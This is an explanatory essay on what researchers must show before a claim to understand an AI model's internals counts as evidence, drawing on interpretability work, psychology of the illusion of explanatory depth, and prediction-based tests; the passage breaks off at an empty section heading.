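# What a person must demonstrate before a claim to understand the inside of an AI model counts as evidence about the model

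## What the claim "I understand this model" says

Neural networks, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and image classifiers, learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules that developers wrote. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research studies the finished model to try to find out what it has learned and why it behaves as it does. The findings often reach other people as a short claim such as "I understand how this model works."

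The claim "I understand this model" can mean two things. The speaker may be describing her own experience of looking at the model and no longer feeling puzzled. This is felt comprehension, the feeling of having understood something, whether or not one has. Or she may be claiming that the model works in a particular way, which she could state.

On the first reading she has some authority. Most philosophers hold that people know their own mental states more securely than they know the outside world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). A minority disagree, and experiments from 1977 described in the entry give them some support. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found that people explained their choice of a product by its quality, when all the products were identical and position had apparently decided the choice. But even perfect knowledge of her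 own mind would not include knowledge of a neural network, which is outside it. It would be odd for a colleague to deny that she feels she understands the model, but disputing her account of how it works is an ordinary part of science.

The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the vehicle of understanding from its object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains. A map of Manhattan is a vehicle, and the streets are its object. A researcher's mental picture of an AI model is also a vehicle, and she cannot learn whether it matches the model by inspecting the picture alone.

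Decisions about a model depend on what the model will do. Suppose a software firm is considering whether to let a model check code before release, and the engineer who studied the model says she understands it. If she is only reporting how she feels, her statement can be true even if the model does something quite different from what she thinks. Her feeling is evidence about the model only if she is mostly right when she feels this way. To establish that, the firm needs a record of her past explanations, checked against the models they were about, and a firm that has such checks can usually apply them directly to her present claim. So only the claim about the model can support the decision, and only as far as somebody has tested it. Demonstrated understanding is understanding that a person shows by succeeding at a task they could have failed, with results that others can check.

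### A toy model that sorts brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules that a small network might follow when it reads a string of round brackets and answers yes or no. Both are easy to state using a running balance, which starts at zero, goes up by one for each opening bracket and goes down by one for each closing bracket.

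- The counting rule accepts a string if the balance ends at zero, so that there are as many opening as closing brackets.
- The nesting rule accepts a string if the balance ends at zero and never drops below zero on the way, so that no closing bracket comes too early.

| String | Running balance | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | no | no |
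| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no |

The rules agree most of the time. Of the 16 possible strings of length four, six have equal counts and two of those six nest properly, so the rules disagree on four strings. At length twenty they disagree on about 16 per cent. Li and colleagues trained 270 classifiers on this task and removed the strings on which the rules disagree from the training data, so a network can score perfectly in training with either rule. Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task for this reason in *Patterning*, a paper on steering what networks learn.

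Suppose two engineers study one of these networks. Each watches it sort thousands of strings correctly, looks at its insides for a while, and comes away satisfied that she understands it. One says the network counts brackets, and the other says it checks nesting. Both may be describing their own state of mind accurately, but at most one of them is right about the network, and perhaps neither is. This matters if a code editor uses the network to flag mismatched brackets, because a network that counts would accept `())(`, which compilers reject.

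### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The last layer's numbers give the output. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors, and after training they stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes on the way to an answer are its activations, which change with the input. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

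One could build a bracket classifier by hand. Its input would be 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. A single unit (a "neuron") with a weight of 1 on every position then computes the final balance, which is 0 for `(())` and 1 for `(()`. A network that outputs yes exactly when this number is zero follows the counting rule. For the nesting rule, one could add a neuron for each position that computes the balance up to that point, flips its sign and replaces negative results with zero. Its activation is above zero only when closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. The network outputs no if any of these added neurons has an activation above zero, as the third does for `())(`, where its activation is 1.

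In this hand-made network, "the closing brackets have run ahead" is a feature, which is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something. The neurons that compute it and their connections to the output form a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task.

Trained networks are seldom so tidy. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who examined text-reading networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length and brackets. These neurons turned out to be a poor guide to the rest, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Partly for this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) rejects the single neuron as the natural unit of analysis. A feature may be a pattern spread over many neurons, in which case a researcher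 has to propose that it exists and look for evidence.

Most of the work relevant to the claim "I understand this model" belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internals to explain its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues divide its main method into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Some researchers start instead from a concept, such as "deception", and search for parts that correspond to it. Barez and colleagues count the work as mechanistic only if it also includes interventions, which are deliberate changes to the internals made to see how the output changes.

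A claim to understand a model rests on assumptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the usual ones: that activations hold the variables of the computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms which people can at least partly describe. It also notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so two researchers can both claim to have produced one and mean different things.

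### Knowing every number

Interpretability researchers who hold a model's weights have access that a biologist would envy. They can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number they like. Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and the independent researcher Louis Jaburi emphasize this access in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They write that researchers know all the parts and still do not understand the system.

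They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to identify what is missing. One can describe an information-processing machine by what it computes and why, by the algorithm it uses, or by the physical or mathematical operations that carry out the algorithm. For the bracket classifier, "it accepts strings with equal counts" describes what it computes. The algorithm might be a running balance, or two separate tallies that the network compares at the end. The operations are multiplications and additions, which researchers know completely from the weights, but they still have to work out the algorithm.

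The printout allows exact prediction in the sense that anyone can run the network on `())(` and see its output. But this gives the output for only one string, and it doesn't help that person predict what the network will do on the next string, or explain why.

Good behaviour also doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. On photographs of fishermen with their catch, such a model performs just like one that recognises fish. Wang and Murfet point out that many settings of the weights produce the same function, so two networks can give the same answer on every possible input and still differ inside. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examined transformers, the network design behind current language models, after training on brackets of several types. A programmer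 would match such brackets with a stack, a memory that releases the most recent item first, and earlier researchers had described attention patterns (how strongly the network draws on each earlier symbol) that would do the same. The trained networks typically did not show those patterns exactly, and very different internal solutions can perform equally well on the training data. Someone who expects a stack may therefore see one in a single attention pattern even if the network doesn't use one.

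### What an explanation has to be

Someone who claims to understand a model must be able to explain how its internals produce a behaviour, and the explanation must be specific enough that it could be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic.

The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network rather than the whole system people use. That system also includes software that picks words from the network's output, calls tools or adds instructions. If the code editor strips out spaces and comments before the bracket classifier receives the code, that may explain much about the editor without explaining anything about the classifier.

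An explanation of a model must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example of an explanation that fails this requirement, in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each event causes the next, but the aether doesn't exist. An engineer's claim that the classifier "keeps a running balance" fails in the same way if no pattern in the activations corresponds to a balance.

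Third, the explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. An explanation of why a heated rod expanded would describe its atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" skips these steps and only cites a law. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but also skips the steps. An explanation of the classifier would describe which activations hold the count and how later layers turn that count into a yes or a no. "It learned to count from its training data" does not explain the classifier because it leaves these steps out.

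The last condition is that the explanation be falsifiable. It should yield testable predictions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). For example, "The network accepts every string with equal counts" would be false if the network rejected `())(`, but no output would disprove "The network has a sense of balance."

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false, because they specify only what kind of statement the speaker must make. Whether the statement is true of the model is a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that the explanation's intermediate steps closely match the activations at each layer, in addition to its outputs matching the model's. If the engineer describes a running balance but the network compares two tallies, her explanation has the wrong mechanism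 even though it and the network both correctly answer yes on `(())`.

The ontic condition is the most disputable of the four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that no obvious test shows whether a proposed feature is real. They rely instead on an argument from the philosophy of science, that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not roughly true. Li and colleagues take the opposite view, that an account of a network's internals is good enough if it lets people predict what the network will do, whether or not the network works by the structure the account describes. This disagreement matters less once the speaker says which claim she is making. "I can tell from its internals that it will reject `())(`" is a claim about behaviour, while "It rejects `())(` because this circuit detects the early closing bracket" is also a claim about mechanism and so needs more evidence.

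### Which model, which behaviour, which inputs, how much detail

"I understand this model" is an incomplete claim, much as "I am taller" is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the goal as an explanation of a particular model's behaviour on a particular set of data. They add a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Anyone making the claim has to name four things before it can be tested.

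"This model" means one particular set of weights. Two networks with the same design and training data can end up following different rules, so "a network trained on brackets" does not identify anything specific enough to be right about. Developers also keep changing models after release, so an explanation of last month's weights describes an earlier snapshot, as Barez and colleagues observe of test results.

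It matters which behaviour the claim covers, because nobody explains everything that a large model does. Most current methods for finding circuits explain why a language model produced one particular token (a word or piece of a word), which is not enough to explain how it writes an essay. According to Barez and colleagues, behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

The bracket classifier shows why the range of inputs matters. On strings like those in its training set, "it counts" and "it checks nesting" predict the same answers, so someone describing only its behaviour on those strings can say either. Someone making a claim about all strings has to choose between them.

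The level of detail covers both how deep the explanation goes and how closely it has to fit the model. One engineer may offer only the rule, another the algorithm, and a third the role of every neuron. Each may claim to be right on every string or on 95 per cent of them, but the other 5 per cent could be the strings that matter. How much detail is enough depends on what the listener wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much closer one. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

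With the blanks filled in, the first engineer's claim might be: "This network, with the weights saved on Monday, answers yes to a string of up to forty brackets exactly when the opening and closing brackets are equal in number, and it does so by keeping a running balance in its second layer." This is clumsier than "I understand how it works", but her colleague can now disagree with a specific part of it, and both of them know to try the string `())(`.

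## Why the feeling of understanding is not enough

Two engineers can feel equally sure of opposite accounts of the same bracket classifier, so at least one of them feels that she understands it when she does not. That could be bad luck. People rely on similar feelings every day, for instance that they know the way to the station, and mostly they get there. The argument against relying on felt comprehension of an AI model has three premises:

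1. To understand something is to be able to do certain things.
2. The feeling of understanding is a separate signal, and a person can have it without the ability.
3. With AI models people often have the feeling without the ability, and they cannot tell from the inside when this is so.

If all three premises hold, the feeling alone does not support the claim "I understand this model". The third premise matters most. People are right to trust their eyesight even though it also sometimes misleads them, because its mistakes are rare and a second look usually reveals them.

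### What a person who understands can do

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that understanding is not a sensation, an experience or a state of mind. He imagined a person who watches someone write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly feels that he can go on. If he then writes 41, he has probably seen that each gap is two larger than the last, but if he writes 35, he had not understood the series, however strong the feeling was.

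In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Ylikoski (2009) builds on this view. He treats understanding as an ability that rests on knowing what depends on what. Someone with this knowledge can work out what would have happened if things had been different, and what will happen if somebody changes them. Ylikoski names three ways to show this understanding.

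One way to show an understanding of something is to control it. A person who understands a device can get it to do what she wants, repair it or even build a new one, and the more kinds of failure she can repair, the better she understands it. Another way is to predict how the thing will behave. This is often the only option when nobody can interfere with it, and it counts for more when the predictions are precise and cover a wide range of circumstances. A third way is to explain the thing by stating the principles at work and answering questions about why it behaved one way and not another. For the bracket classifier, an engineer might change a few weights so that the network starts to accept `())(`, predict its answers on strings she has not tried, or say why it rejected a particular string.

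Ylikoski does not treat any of these as the whole of understanding. A person may handle or predict something well without being able to say how she does it, and science also requires that she can say how. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts that in the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton showed that he could solve the problem by calculating the right answer, but the explanation he gave in words was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

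Some philosophers think understanding is a correct mental model of the thing understood, and would call the ability merely its result. Ylikoski grants that a mental model may cause the ability. But people judge whether somebody understands by how she performs, and they judge her mental model the same way. This disagreement makes little difference to a claim about an AI model. If a correct mental model produces the ability, then a researcher who turns out to lack the ability gives others good reason to doubt her mental model.

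### The feeling without the ability

Ylikoski argues that many people think of understanding as an experience because an experience usually goes with it. People have a sense of understanding, a feeling of having grasped something, and they easily confuse this with understanding itself. He classes it with the "feeling of knowing" that psychologists study, such as the feeling that one knows a name one cannot quite recall. These feelings are judgements about one's own knowledge and give no direct access to it, so people sometimes feel they understand when they do not, and sometimes understand without feeling anything. Ylikoski therefore calls the feeling a fallible indicator.

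The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, work. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and finally read an expert's explanation. Along the way, they re-rated how well they had understood the items at the start.

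According to Ylikoski, participants in several studies rated their own understanding much lower each time they re-rated it, and they often expressed shock at how little they knew. Keil calls this the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from ordinary overconfidence because people judged their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures and stories quite accurately. They mainly misjudged their knowledge of how things work, which is also the kind of knowledge a person claims when they say they understand a model.

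Silk-Eglit and Kurtz question whether people are as deluded as this suggests. When they directed participants to think about how an item physically works instead of what it does for its user, the participants' ratings came closer to how well they could actually explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example. Someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Some of Rozenblit and Keil's participants may likewise have meant, truthfully, that they knew how to use a zip. Even so, the feeling of understanding is no better a guide to whether someone can explain a mechanism. A researcher who feels that she understands a model may also be thinking of what it does, without noticing that she has skipped the harder question of how it works.

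Trying to explain one device also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other devices. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices on a seven-point scale, tried to explain one of them and then rated all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the five they had not. The usual account is that a person who tries to explain a helicopter discovers gaps in her knowledge of helicopters, but that does not explain why her rating for zips should also fall.

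A second experiment, with 327 people, included a group who only copied out a description of a bedroom. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half the drop among people who had tried to explain something. In a third experiment, Meyers and colleagues mixed devices with snow, earthquakes and economic policy, and trying to explain one thing again lowered people's ratings for the others.

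A person who lowers her rating for zips after struggling with a helicopter has learned nothing about zips. She may be making a sensible correction, because if she was overconfident about one thing she was probably overconfident about others. But her feeling of understanding changed while her knowledge of zips did not, so the feeling cannot simply be a measure of the knowledge. The original effect may also be smaller than it looked, since people in the copying group seem to have lowered their ratings a little just because they were asked twice.

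A person can understand something incompletely without being under an illusion. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists' understanding is rarely or never complete, and that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do. A reply, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that they don't define "illusion" precisely enough and rely on a narrow idea of explanation. The objection is fair in such cases. For example, an engineer may know that the bracket classifier rejects a string when the running balance drops below zero, and say openly that she doesn't know how the layers compute the balance. She understands part of the network and is under no illusion. People who use Newton's theory of gravity to plan a bridge are not deceived either, though Einstein later improved on the theory.

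The word "illusion" is better reserved for cases in which someone overestimates what she has understood. This narrows the premise but doesn't refute it, because the feeling is a poor guide to how much a person has understood. Ylikoski observes that the feeling tends to arrive all at once ("Now I got it!"), while understanding comes in degrees and may cover only some aspects of a thing. The engineer with partial understanding avoids the illusion only because she has said which part she understands and other people can check it.

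### Reading a tidy circuit diagram

Rozenblit and Keil suggest four causes of the illusion. Their participants were thinking about zips and can openers, so applying the causes to AI research takes some guesswork, but all four seem to fit a common situation in that field. Suppose an engineer opens a colleague's report on the bracket classifier and finds a diagram of three boxes connected by arrows and labelled "running balance", "early closing bracket" and "reject". She follows the arrows, everything fits, and she feels that she understands the network.

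People confuse what they know with what they can read off what is in front of them. The engineer can answer any question about which box feeds which while the diagram is on her screen. If she closed it and tried to redraw it from memory, she might not be able to say which layer holds the balance, or whether the first box connects directly to the third.

People also mistake knowledge at one level for knowledge at the level below. Someone who knows that brakes slow a car, and that a brake has lines and pads, easily gets the impression that she also knows how the lines and pads work. The label "early closing bracket" similarly names a job. In the hand-made network of the previous section, one neuron per position did this job. A trained network might do it quite differently, and the label would be the same.

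The third cause is that explanations have no obvious finishing point. Unlike someone naming the capital of France, someone explaining a mechanism usually doesn't know what a complete answer looks like, so it is hard for her to test herself. This is worse for neural networks than for zips, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a mechanistic description of a network. The engineer can't compare the three boxes with a finished explanation to see how much is missing.

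Finally, people seldom have to produce explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. An engineer may read dozens of circuit diagrams in a year, but unless she regularly writes down what a diagram implies for a new input and then runs the model, she never finds out how many she misunderstood.

Ylikoski adds a cause that applies especially to scientists. They study many things through mathematics, models and diagrams that take effort to learn, and they may confuse understanding the theory with understanding the thing it describes. A person can fully understand a false theory. If the three boxes describe the nesting rule but the network counts brackets, the engineer can answer every question about the diagram correctly and still be wrong about how the network responds to `())(`. A plausible diagram offers little protection against this mistake, since some interpretability methods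 produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks.

The colleague who drew the circuit may also become surer of it while writing it up, without having run any new experiment. Ylikoski cites psychological work on an "explanation effect", in which people consider something more probable once they have a story that explains it. They have to treat a hypothesis as true for long enough to explain it, and this makes them more confident that it is true.

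### What happened when researchers tested people on explained models

Between 2020 and 2024, three research groups gave people explanations of AI models, asked how well they understood, and tested their understanding. The models were small and simple by later standards, and most of the explanations showed how parts of the input affected the output rather than describing circuits. The experiments are still useful here because they measured the feeling of understanding and the ability in the same people.

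Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. Some worked with a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that predicted from a person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten students took a second test with new material. The students predicted the network's output, received explanations, and predicted again. In one version, they saw an input and the network's answer, then predicted whether an edit to the input would change the answer. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions.

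They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives each word or entry a weight for how much it pushed the network towards its answer. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the answer nearly always stays the same. A third method shows a similar example that the network has learned to use as a reference (a "prototype"), and a fourth edits the input step by step until the answer flips. The fifth combines the other four.

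Only two explanation methods clearly improved the students' accuracy. LIME raised it by about 11 percentage points on the income records, and prototypes raised it by between 9 and 10 points on edited inputs. In one example, the network judged a film review positive when it called the film "bittersweet", but negative after an edit that changed the word to "teary" and made two other changes. After the students had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers were right. Anchor's explanation gave "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive verdict, which does not indicate what the network will do when the word is gone.

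Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 according to whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings, averaging 5.10 on the income records, but changed accuracy on those records by only 0.3 points, give or take about ten. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between how highly students rated an explanation and how well they then predicted. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the estimated change in the chance of a correct prediction was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records.

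Both ranges include zero, so the experiment gave no evidence that students who found an explanation illuminating could predict the network any better. It did not rule out a link either, as Hase and Bansal say. If the true figure were 5 points per step, a student who gave a 7 might do about 30 points better than one who gave a 1, which would be well worth knowing. But anyone who asks people whether an explanation helped them cannot simply assume such a link.

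LIME and Anchor only approximate what a model does, so one might blame the explanations for any mistakes. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, removed this possibility by using two kinds of model simple enough to explain exactly, both of which predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four accurate explanations:

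- a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changes when two measurements vary
- a statement of the smallest change that would alter the prediction
- the structure of the model itself

For each explanation, the participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left open. For example, the bar chart might show that body mass index and insulin matter, but it does not show whether raising them would increase or decrease the predicted risk.

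On the statements the explanations could settle, 85 per cent of participants were right about the map, 68 per cent about the bar chart, 53 per cent about the smallest change and 50 per cent about the model's structure. They did much worse on the statements the explanations left open, where the best result was 39 per cent, for the smallest change. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent.

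Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-interpret the explanations they find easiest. Their data only partly support this. People read more into the map and the bar chart than into the smallest change. But they also over-interpreted the structure of the model, which was the hardest explanation to understand, and the difference between it and the two easy explanations was not statistically significant.

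People's confidence was not a reliable sign that they were right. When the explanation settled whether the statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. When the explanation left the matter open, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer tended to be more confident than those who saw that they could not. This second difference was significant for the bar chart and the model's structure, but not for the other two explanations.

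Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tracked people's feeling of understanding throughout a test. Participants played private lenders on an online platform, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and it used seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with facts that raised the predicted risk shaded red and facts that lowered it shaded blue. They could also look up other requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

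One group of 40 took part over video calls with a supervisor, and 107 others worked alone online. Everyone explored the explanations, wrote down how the model worked, and answered eight questions about what the model would predict. They then saw how many they got right. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more than others. The online group also gave a rating at the beginning, when they had seen only the predictions.

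| Stage | Average rating, supervised group | Average rating, online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The participants had learned something, but most of their answers were wrong, and answering the questions did not make them realize this. Neither group's average rating fell during the test, and the supervised group's rose slightly. The online group's average fell sharply only after Chromik and colleagues showed people the model's real predictions next to their own, and 72 of the 107 then lowered their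 rating.

This is the most direct evidence of the three that people cannot tell from the feeling of understanding whether they understand a model, but it needs two qualifications. The supervised participants lowered their ratings when they had to write down how the model worked, so an honest attempt to explain can expose some overconfidence before any test. The experiment also had no comparison group who only rated themselves several times. Meyers and colleagues found that repeated rating alone can lower ratings, but by less than 0.2 points in their experiments, while the online group's ratings fell by a whole point after seeing the results.

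### Whether experts are better judges

Hardly any of the participants in the three experiments were experts, and none were researchers with long experience of neural networks. A researcher with ten years in the field could reasonably object that results from crowd workers given a table of loans don't show how reliable her own judgement is.

There is some evidence that expertise is not enough to prevent the illusion of understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that other researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's grasp of how things work as coarse and full of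 gaps, and adds that, according to recent views, professional scientists may not be so different.

Ylikoski offers several reasons to expect this, as hypotheses that psychologists could test. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else, and their training deals mostly with data and methods. Journals give detailed instructions for reporting both, but none for presenting an explanation, which often ends up half-stated in the discussion section. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could also eventually read an expert's account of the zip and see what they had missed, while scientists at the frontier of a field have no such account to check against. An interpretability researcher who explains a newly discovered circuit is in this position.

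Scientists also depend on each other's understanding. A researcher may say "we understand this circuit" when a colleague analysed half of it. She can't tell from her own feeling of understanding what he knows, so she often has to go by his reputation. He has reasons to sound confident, because authority is useful in a scientific career. Ylikoski notes that when scientists choose what to work on, they are often judging how much a line of research will explain one day, which is easy to confuse with how much it explains now.

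Shiffrin and colleagues argue that people can overestimate their understanding of even familiar tools. In their experience, researchers with a sophisticated knowledge of statistics believe they understand linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data, better than they do. As an example of how a mature field can deal with this problem, they point to aircraft manufacturers, which test their designs in wind tunnels before building them even though the equations of fluid flow are old and well established.

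Experts can still learn how far to trust their own judgment if they regularly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, for example, make a prediction every day and can check it the next. An interpretability researcher could do the same by regularly writing down what her explanations implied and then running the model. Ylikoski is not sure how well this would work, since research on reading comprehension shows that people do not easily learn to judge their own comprehension. If she did succeed, her expertise would matter because of the checks she had made, and years of reading circuit diagrams without such checks would not have the same effect.

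### What the feeling is good for

Researchers could hardly work without a sense of understanding. Following Keil, Ylikoski describes several uses for it. It gives people the confidence to try something, and its absence is a sensible reason to hold back. It guides their search for information and signals when they know enough to stop. The pleasure of satisfying their curiosity also helps keep them in research. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, argues that there can be no theory without illusion, and that illusions become a problem only when scientists grow complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding.

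The feeling of understanding also makes people stop investigating. In daily life, stopping early is usually right. Learning everything about a can opener would take far more time than it is worth, since a person only needs to know enough to open the can, and if she is wrong, she finds out at once. An engineer deciding whether a model may check code before release needs to know how it handles rare inputs, but she may feel that she understands the model long before she has learned this. If she is wrong, the model may still work well for months before such an input turns up.

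The feeling of understanding may also come earliest for the wrong explanations. *The Flatland Fallacy*, an article about research in psychology, describes a bias in which simple accounts give people the sense that they understand complex things. A diagram of a network with three boxes and two arrows is more satisfying than one with three hundred boxes, whether or not the network works that way. Shiffrin and colleagues write that a plausible and satisfying explanation can leave scientists less motivated to look deeper.

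A researcher can keep the benefits of the feeling by treating it as a reason to start testing. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists regard every explanation as provisional, and suggests exposing illusions through preregistration (recording predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data) and formal modelling (stating a theory in mathematics or code so that its consequences are definite). The engineer studying the bracket classifier would write "it will reject `())(`" when the diagram seems clear to her, and then run the network.

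The philosopher J. D. Trout comes close to saying that the feeling of understanding counts for nothing. He argues that overconfidence often distorts the feeling and makes it a highly unreliable source of information, and he would give up the notion of understanding altogether. Ylikoski objects that Trout relies on a general human bias towards overconfidence, which some critics dispute, and cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Keil's experiments avoid this weakness because they concern a specific error about how things work. They also do not require anyone to give up the notion of understanding. If understanding is an ability, people can test for it directly, however unreliable the feeling is.

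Trout's view of the feeling is stronger than the evidence supports. Hase and Bansal could not rule out that higher ratings go with better predictions, and the participants in Chromik and colleagues' study did know a little about the model they felt they understood. The feeling's value as evidence depends on how often a person has it when she is right compared with when she is wrong.

Suppose a researcher has formed 100 explanations of circuits, of which 30 are correct. She felt sure of 27 of the correct ones and 56 of the incorrect ones, so she was right in 27 of the 83 cases where she felt sure, or 33 per cent. Since 30 per cent of all her explanations were correct, her feeling sure is almost no evidence that an explanation is correct. If she had felt sure of only 7 of the incorrect ones, she would have been right in 27 of 34 cases, or 79 per cent, and her feeling would have been good evidence.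 The feeling could be equally strong in both cases, so she would have to check the explanations against the models to find out which case she was in.

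## Predicting what the model will do

A researcher who feels she understands a model can test this by predicting what it will do on some inputs and then running it. The test is fair only if she has never seen the model answer those inputs and she records her predictions before anyone sees the outputs. She also can't run the model, or a copy of it, to make her predictions, because then anyone with the weights could score perfectly without understanding the model.

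In forward prediction, she receives a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual prediction, she sees an input and the model's answer, and predicts whether a particular edit to the input would change that answer. With the bracket classifier, a forward question is whether it will accept `())(`. A counterfactual question is whether a network that accepts `(())` would still accept the string if its last bracket moved to the front, giving `)(()`. A network that counts brackets would accept the new string, because it still has two of each kind, but a network that checks nesting would not.

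Counterfactual questions are a good way to test explanations, since an explanation of an answer should imply which changes to the input would change the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A forecaster predicts the model's answer to the edited input twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favor. Hase and Bansal also compared students' predictions before and after they saw explanations.

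The tester has to choose the edits carefully. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, warn that an edit to a single fact doesn't test whether an explanation captures how several facts combine, and that random edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient with a medically impossible record. If an edit goes too far, the forecaster needs information that the explanation doesn't give. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the forecaster also needs to know what the model would say a dollar bill weighs.

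### Forecasting from the outside

Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year can often predict which requests it will refuse without ever having seen its weights. Correct predictions therefore don't show that a person knows anything about the model's internals.

Stanford's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS) ran a contest in this kind of forecasting from September to November 2026. Entrants to *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* submitted code that estimated the probability that a given AI system had answered a given question correctly. AIMS compared the estimates with recorded answers that it had never released. The code received the text of the question and a description of the system, including its name, developer, release date and settings. It received no weights or activations and could not run the system on the question, so a team could win without knowing how any of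 the systems worked inside.

A forecaster can be accurate without seeing inside the model. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a small model that judges whether a language model's answer is correct without access to the language model's internals. Pinocchio's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and the confidence that the language models expressed gave 0.65. Pinocchio reads the answer before judging it, so this is not quite forecasting, but it shows how much an observer can learn from text alone.

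A researcher who claims to understand a model's internals has to predict what the model will do better than someone who has only observed its behavior. The evidence for her claim is how much her score exceeds the observer's.

### Calculating the gain

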